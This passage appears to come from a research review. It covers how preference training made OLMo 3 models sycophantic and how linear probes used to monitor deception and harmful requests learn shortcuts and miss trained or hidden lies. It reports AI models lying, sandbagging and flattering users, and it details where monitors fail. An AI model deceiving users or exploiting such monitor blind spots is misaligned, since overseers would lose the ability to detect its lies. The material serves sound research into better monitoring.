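Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They computed a difference-of-means direction for agreeing with a user's opinion and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In OLMo 3, the preference data activated the direction slightly more on average than the SFT data (0.066 against 0.052), but SFT used about 17 times as many examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

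This method can find examples that resemble sycophancy, but it would miss a signal that exists only in the contrast between two authors. The researchers say that the scores do not establish a cause. In OLMo 3, subtracting their direction lowered sycophancy in open-ended replies by 11 points out of 100, but adding it raised sycophancy by less than 1 point.

They conclude that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. The strong and weak pairs in OLMo 3 support that conclusion, even though they are part of preference training, because no person compared the replies. The developers determined the labels by choosing which models wrote the replies.

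### A penalty during preference training

Blank and colleagues tested whether a few bad pairs caused the increase in sycophancy. They scored each pair by how closely the difference between its replies matched the change in activations that DPO had produced. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent, so the method can work when the cause is more concentrated. Fel and colleagues chose pairs using a different direction, and removing 30,000 reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount.

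The amount of data needed also suggests the signal is spread out. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the strong and weak authors were enough to reproduce the full increase. By contrast, reversing about 500 well-chosen labels had a large effect in the safety data that Shi and colleagues studied.

Fel and colleagues instead applied the reliance penalty that had corrected their bird and X-ray classifiers. They computed a sycophancy direction by contrasting the pre-DPO model's activations for replies that gave in with those for replies that held firm. During DPO, they left the preference data unchanged and penalised this direction's influence on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies.

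Sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the models kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks of general ability. These results held for OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, but the result for the 32B model is less certain because DPO had increased its sycophancy less.

Most alternatives reduced sycophancy but also reduced capability gains, much as a lower learning rate did. These included filtering the data, adjusting the reward for individual replies, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Adding the sycophancy direction to the activations during training worked moderately well.

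The form of the penalty mattered more than it had for images. Multiplying the gradient by the position along the direction worked, but adding noise or swapping positions between examples did not. Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful versions work only when individual examples show some sign of the behaviour. Every picture in Waterbirds has a visible background, but hardly any of these pairs contain sycophancy.

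The model retained the concept. Throughout training, a new linear probe could still perfectly separate replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The original direction became slightly worse at separating them, with its score falling from 0.981 to 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Most of the correction happened just below the layer where the researchers applied the penalty. Copying five adjacent layers from the corrected model into an ordinary DPO model achieved about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy.

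These results cover only one form of sycophancy, changing a correct answer to a factual question after a challenge. Fel and colleagues also derived the direction from such conversations, so the penalty may not prevent flattery or agreement with opinions. The user in the test is always wrong, so a model could do well by refusing to change any answer.

### Looking in the data or in the model

The OLMo 3 case shows that inspecting every training pair can fail to reveal the source of a proxy. A judge that reads one pair at a time cannot detect that the model that wrote the chosen replies would give in when challenged in another conversation. Testing the models that wrote the replies would have revealed this difference in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use replies from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by drawing them from a large pool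 of models.

Looking inside the model was more useful for correction, but it did not reveal the problem. Fel and colleagues needed a behavioural test that had already shown the sycophancy, and examples of replies that gave in or held firm. Their direction was also a poor guide to the preference pairs. The words that activated it most followed much the same pattern as those for a random direction, and automatic descriptions of these words mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries.

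A third approach is to use a model to read the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* for datasets that pass on a trait without mentioning it, such as lists of numbers written by a model instructed to love cats. Their method searches for the instruction that would make the dataset most probable. In theory, this is the original instruction, because the model's predictions would match the data less well with any other.

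Searching through all possible texts is impractical, so the method first optimises a string of numbers that takes the place of an instruction. It then asks the model to put this string into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Seven established methods for optimising text never found the right animal, and an eighth found it in 7 of 20 attempts.

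Hu and colleagues also recovered the instruction behind subsets of real preference data, but those subsets contained the pairs that agreed most strongly with a known instruction, which makes the task easier. Blank and colleagues used the same technique to select the most sycophantic pairs written by the strong and weak models that produced OLMo 3's preference data. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with random pairs, and in one setting not at all. Recovering a description of sycophancy from the complete OLMo 3 data would be much harder.

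## When the probe itself learns a shortcut

The evidence that OLMo 3 still encoded sycophancy after its correction came from a linear probe. Some researchers also want to use probes as monitors that read a language model's activations and raise an alarm when the model lies or receives a harmful request. But a probe is a trained classifier too. If a cue always accompanies the concept in its training examples, the probe can learn the cue instead of the concept, even if the model it reads hasn't learned that shortcut.

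Suppose someone trains a deception probe on stories in which characters lie and on plain honest answers. Every deceptive text is then also role-play, and no honest text is. Let the model's representation be *h* = (*d*, 3*r*), where *d* is +1 for deception and −1 for honesty, and *r* is +1 for role-play and −1 for plain speech. The factor of 3 means that role-play changes the activations more than deception does. All the training texts lie at (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so the difference of means points along (1, 3). So do the weights of a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights. The probe's score is therefore

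1 · *d* + 3 · 3*r* = *d* + 9*r*.

| Text (invented) | *d* | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character lies in a story | +1 | +1 | 10 |
| Plain honest answer | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| A character tells the truth in a story | −1 | +1 | 8 |
| Plain lie to a user | +1 | −1 | −8 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies every training text correctly, but it flags honest role-play as deceptive and misses plain lies. The first number in the representation indicates deception without error, so these mistakes come from the probe.

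Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the four kinds of text are equally common, this probe's AUC is 0.75. On stories alone it is 1, because deceptive stories score 10 and honest ones score 8, yet the probe flags every honest story. A probe can therefore have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms.

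### Linear probes for strategic deception

The best-known deception probes come from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the training method:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it into a conversation as the model's reply.
2. Do this once with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once with a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
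3. Record the activations for each token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which prompt the model received.

Leaving out the last tokens stops the probe from using the statement's truth as a cue, but the probe can still use any other difference between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill et al. also trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

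They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and got AUCs above 0.96. They reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

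Those models lied in response to a prompt, but Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One of them reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On prompted lies, the detectors that used activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, the two earlier detectors, including the 2025 type of probe, fell to 0.52 and 0.50, about as good as guessing. A new probe trained on answers to follow-up questions about lying still reached 0.65.

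A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They needed evidence that the models were lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have memorised the reply, and neither is lying. They found little evidence that the models in earlier tests believed the opposite of what they said, so some previous failures of lie detectors may not have been failures.

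### Honest texts that look deceptive

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 probes on texts that resemble deception but mislead nobody. The table shows the percentage of texts the probes flagged.

| Honest text | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor reciting a line | 87 to 100 |
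| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line | below 36 |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, instruction-trained probe | 4 |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, role-play-trained probe | 96 |

Recital and translation both start from the same kind of deceptive line, but the actor repeats it word for word in a dramatic scene, whereas the translator changes the words and has an ordinary job. The gap between their rates may mean that the probes are responding to the wording, the scene or both. The low rate for aliens is only weakly reassuring, because in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to flag.

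Whether the peasant's mistakes should count as honest is debatable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, whatever character it is playing, because users see the same false content either way. By this definition, a good probe should flag a peasant's false belief, and the 96 per cent would be mostly a success. Flagging recital is more clearly a false alarm, because an actor's line about a grandmother's operation doesn't contradict anything the model believes.

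They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered either as the usual assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther. At first the system prompt gave away the label, since only the characters said false things. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested could not separate true from false there. To find out why, the researchers built three datasets that set truth against another property:

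- Likelihood: earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- A character's belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but does not ask the model to express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

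These three tests work like the image of a cat with elephant skin, but they test the probe instead of the network. Every earlier probe failed at least one of them. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three and had the best overall results. Its success on the compliance test is the least surprising, because its training data already separated truth from compliance.

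### One probe for many kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will detect every kind of deception well. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the statements and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 per cent.

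They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result shows that a probe learns what distinguishes its two prompts, as expected when nothing else differs between the classes. But that difference could also be a tone or a readiness to write fiction, and the original probe often flagged harmless fiction.

The researchers then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

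| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Choosing the best probe after seeing the test results inflates the last figure, but luck doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On datasets they generated for each type of deception, the probe made for that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8. A company that knows what kind of deception it fears can therefore expect some benefit from a matched probe, but it can't rely on the type's name to pick the best one.

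On one dataset, the original probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than chance. The prompts in that dataset often give the model a role that requires lying. In one case, the model was told to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role requires lying, much like the confusion of truth with compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found.

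Truth probes can also fail on sycophantic lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, from definitions to ethics. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but AUC was only about 0.55 on replies in which Llama 3.3 70B had changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So a general direction exists, but probes trained only on ordinary true and false statements don't find it.

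The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. For directions *w* and *u*, and a covariance matrix Σ of the test representations, Ying and colleagues calculated

*w* · Σ*u* / √((*w* · Σ*w*)(*u* · Σ*u*)),

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the two numbers in the representation are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the result is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. It requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, however, so it explains a failure better than it predicts one.

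### Harmful requests and finished solutions

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes trained to flag harmful requests had learned shortcuts. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but sometimes failed badly on other datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained on one collection of harmful questions, caught only 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a second collection and 0.4 per cent in a third. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original datasets, so the harmful and harmless texts in them were easy to tell apart by wording alone.

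To test what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had classified 99.5 per cent of the original requests in one dataset correctly, but it classified only 20.6 per cent of the harmless versions as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these versions without changing their meaning, that figure rose to 96.0 per cent, so the probe had evidently relied on how the requests were phrased. Probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Yet when the researchers asked the language models themselves whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time.

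Features from a sparse autoencoder can mislead in the same way when researchers name them after the labels they separate. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features of good reasoning. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, to measure how well the two groups separated. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that separated the groups best. The higher score is partly circular, because they chose and evaluated the features on the same solutions.

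A classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.84. Three structural properties were enough for an AUC of 0.70: length, whether the reasoning section was finished, and whether the final answer was in a box. The answer was boxed in 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions and 69 per cent of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

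Completeness may not be the main difference, though. The 0.70 figure has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and removing the words that mark a finished answer lowered the text classifier's AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83, so other differences in wording must also separate the groups. Either way, the results don't justify describing these as features of good reasoning.

### Making probes generalize

One way to address these failures is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify that message, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose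 AUC was already close to the maximum.

The instruction worked about as well when it named the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on alarming words. David and Fomin's results suggest that part of the collapse Wang and colleagues saw came from training on a single source of harmful requests and using a fixed threshold. On HarmBench, where one of Wang and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.1 8B had detected 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, David and Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. They don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

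Better training examples can also help. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the situation gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies was 98.0 per cent accurate on the instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were at most 89.3 per cent accurate on the spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Goldowsky-Dill's group had trained on instructed deception, which is easier to produce but seems to be the worse choice.

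Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict which directions a probe may use. They trained only on role-playing scenarios and found the 100 directions in which Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the texts at the two extremes, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars then trained a new probe on the 19 highest-rated directions. The table gives AUC on two kinds of deception absent from the training data. The last column is an upper limit because they chose its directions using labelled test data.

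| Test | All activations | 19 chosen directions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The directions an ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of activations, as expected if the probe had learned a shortcut. The improvement on sandbagging is small, and the researchers studied only one model.

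In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the main directions in which the characters differed, and trained probes using only three of those directions. Both groups involve role-play, so unlike in the invented example, role-play cannot separate them.

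The researchers used the same method for sycophancy. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the restricted probes did better in most pairings where the training and test data came from different datasets. They sometimes did worse when both came from the same dataset, much as retraining a final layer on Waterbirds lowers average accuracy. The sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 replies each, so the individual comparisons are uncertain.

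### Controls from vision research

The most direct fix is to break the correlation in the probe's training data, as balanced groups do for Waterbirds. If the invented training set had equal numbers of all four kinds of text, the average representation would be (1, 0) for deceptive texts and (−1, 0) for honest ones. The difference of means would then point along (1, 0), and role-play would no longer affect the score. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching the two classes on topic, length, tone and style, and adding harmless texts that share the surface features of the target.

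Without such examples, we cannot determine what a probe or feature means. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are male and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine Spanish article could respond to "doctor" or to "male". Only a response to "doctor" would be evidence of bias. However much similar text we tested, we could not tell which it was without sentences that break the pattern, such as ones about men who are not doctors.

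Tests should also hold out whole datasets, as David and Fomin did, instead of splitting one at random. Results for each dataset matter as much as the average. In Natarajan and colleagues' tests, the original probe had an average AUC of 0.689 but scored only 0.374 on one dataset. Average accuracy on Waterbirds can likewise hide poor accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land.

One intervention changes a cue in the text but not whether the text is honest, which shows how much the probe relies on that cue. In the invented example, switching from role-play to plain speech changes the probe's score by 18 points, while switching from deception to honesty changes it by only 2. Another intervention changes the activations along the probe's direction, which shows whether the language model uses that direction.

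Luikham's experiment shows why the second kind of test needs a control. Subtracting a direction for fabrication, derived from lies the model was told to tell, turned 97 per cent of its spontaneous fabrications into honest replies. Subtracting random directions of the same size did so 35 per cent of the time. The effect is still large, but over a third of the replies might have changed regardless of which direction was subtracted. The number of fabrications was also small.

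A direction can detect a concept but fail to change it, since the best directions for the two tasks often differ. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth made Llama 3.3 70B more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may still be useful in a monitor, but only while it stays correlated with the lies the monitor has to catch.
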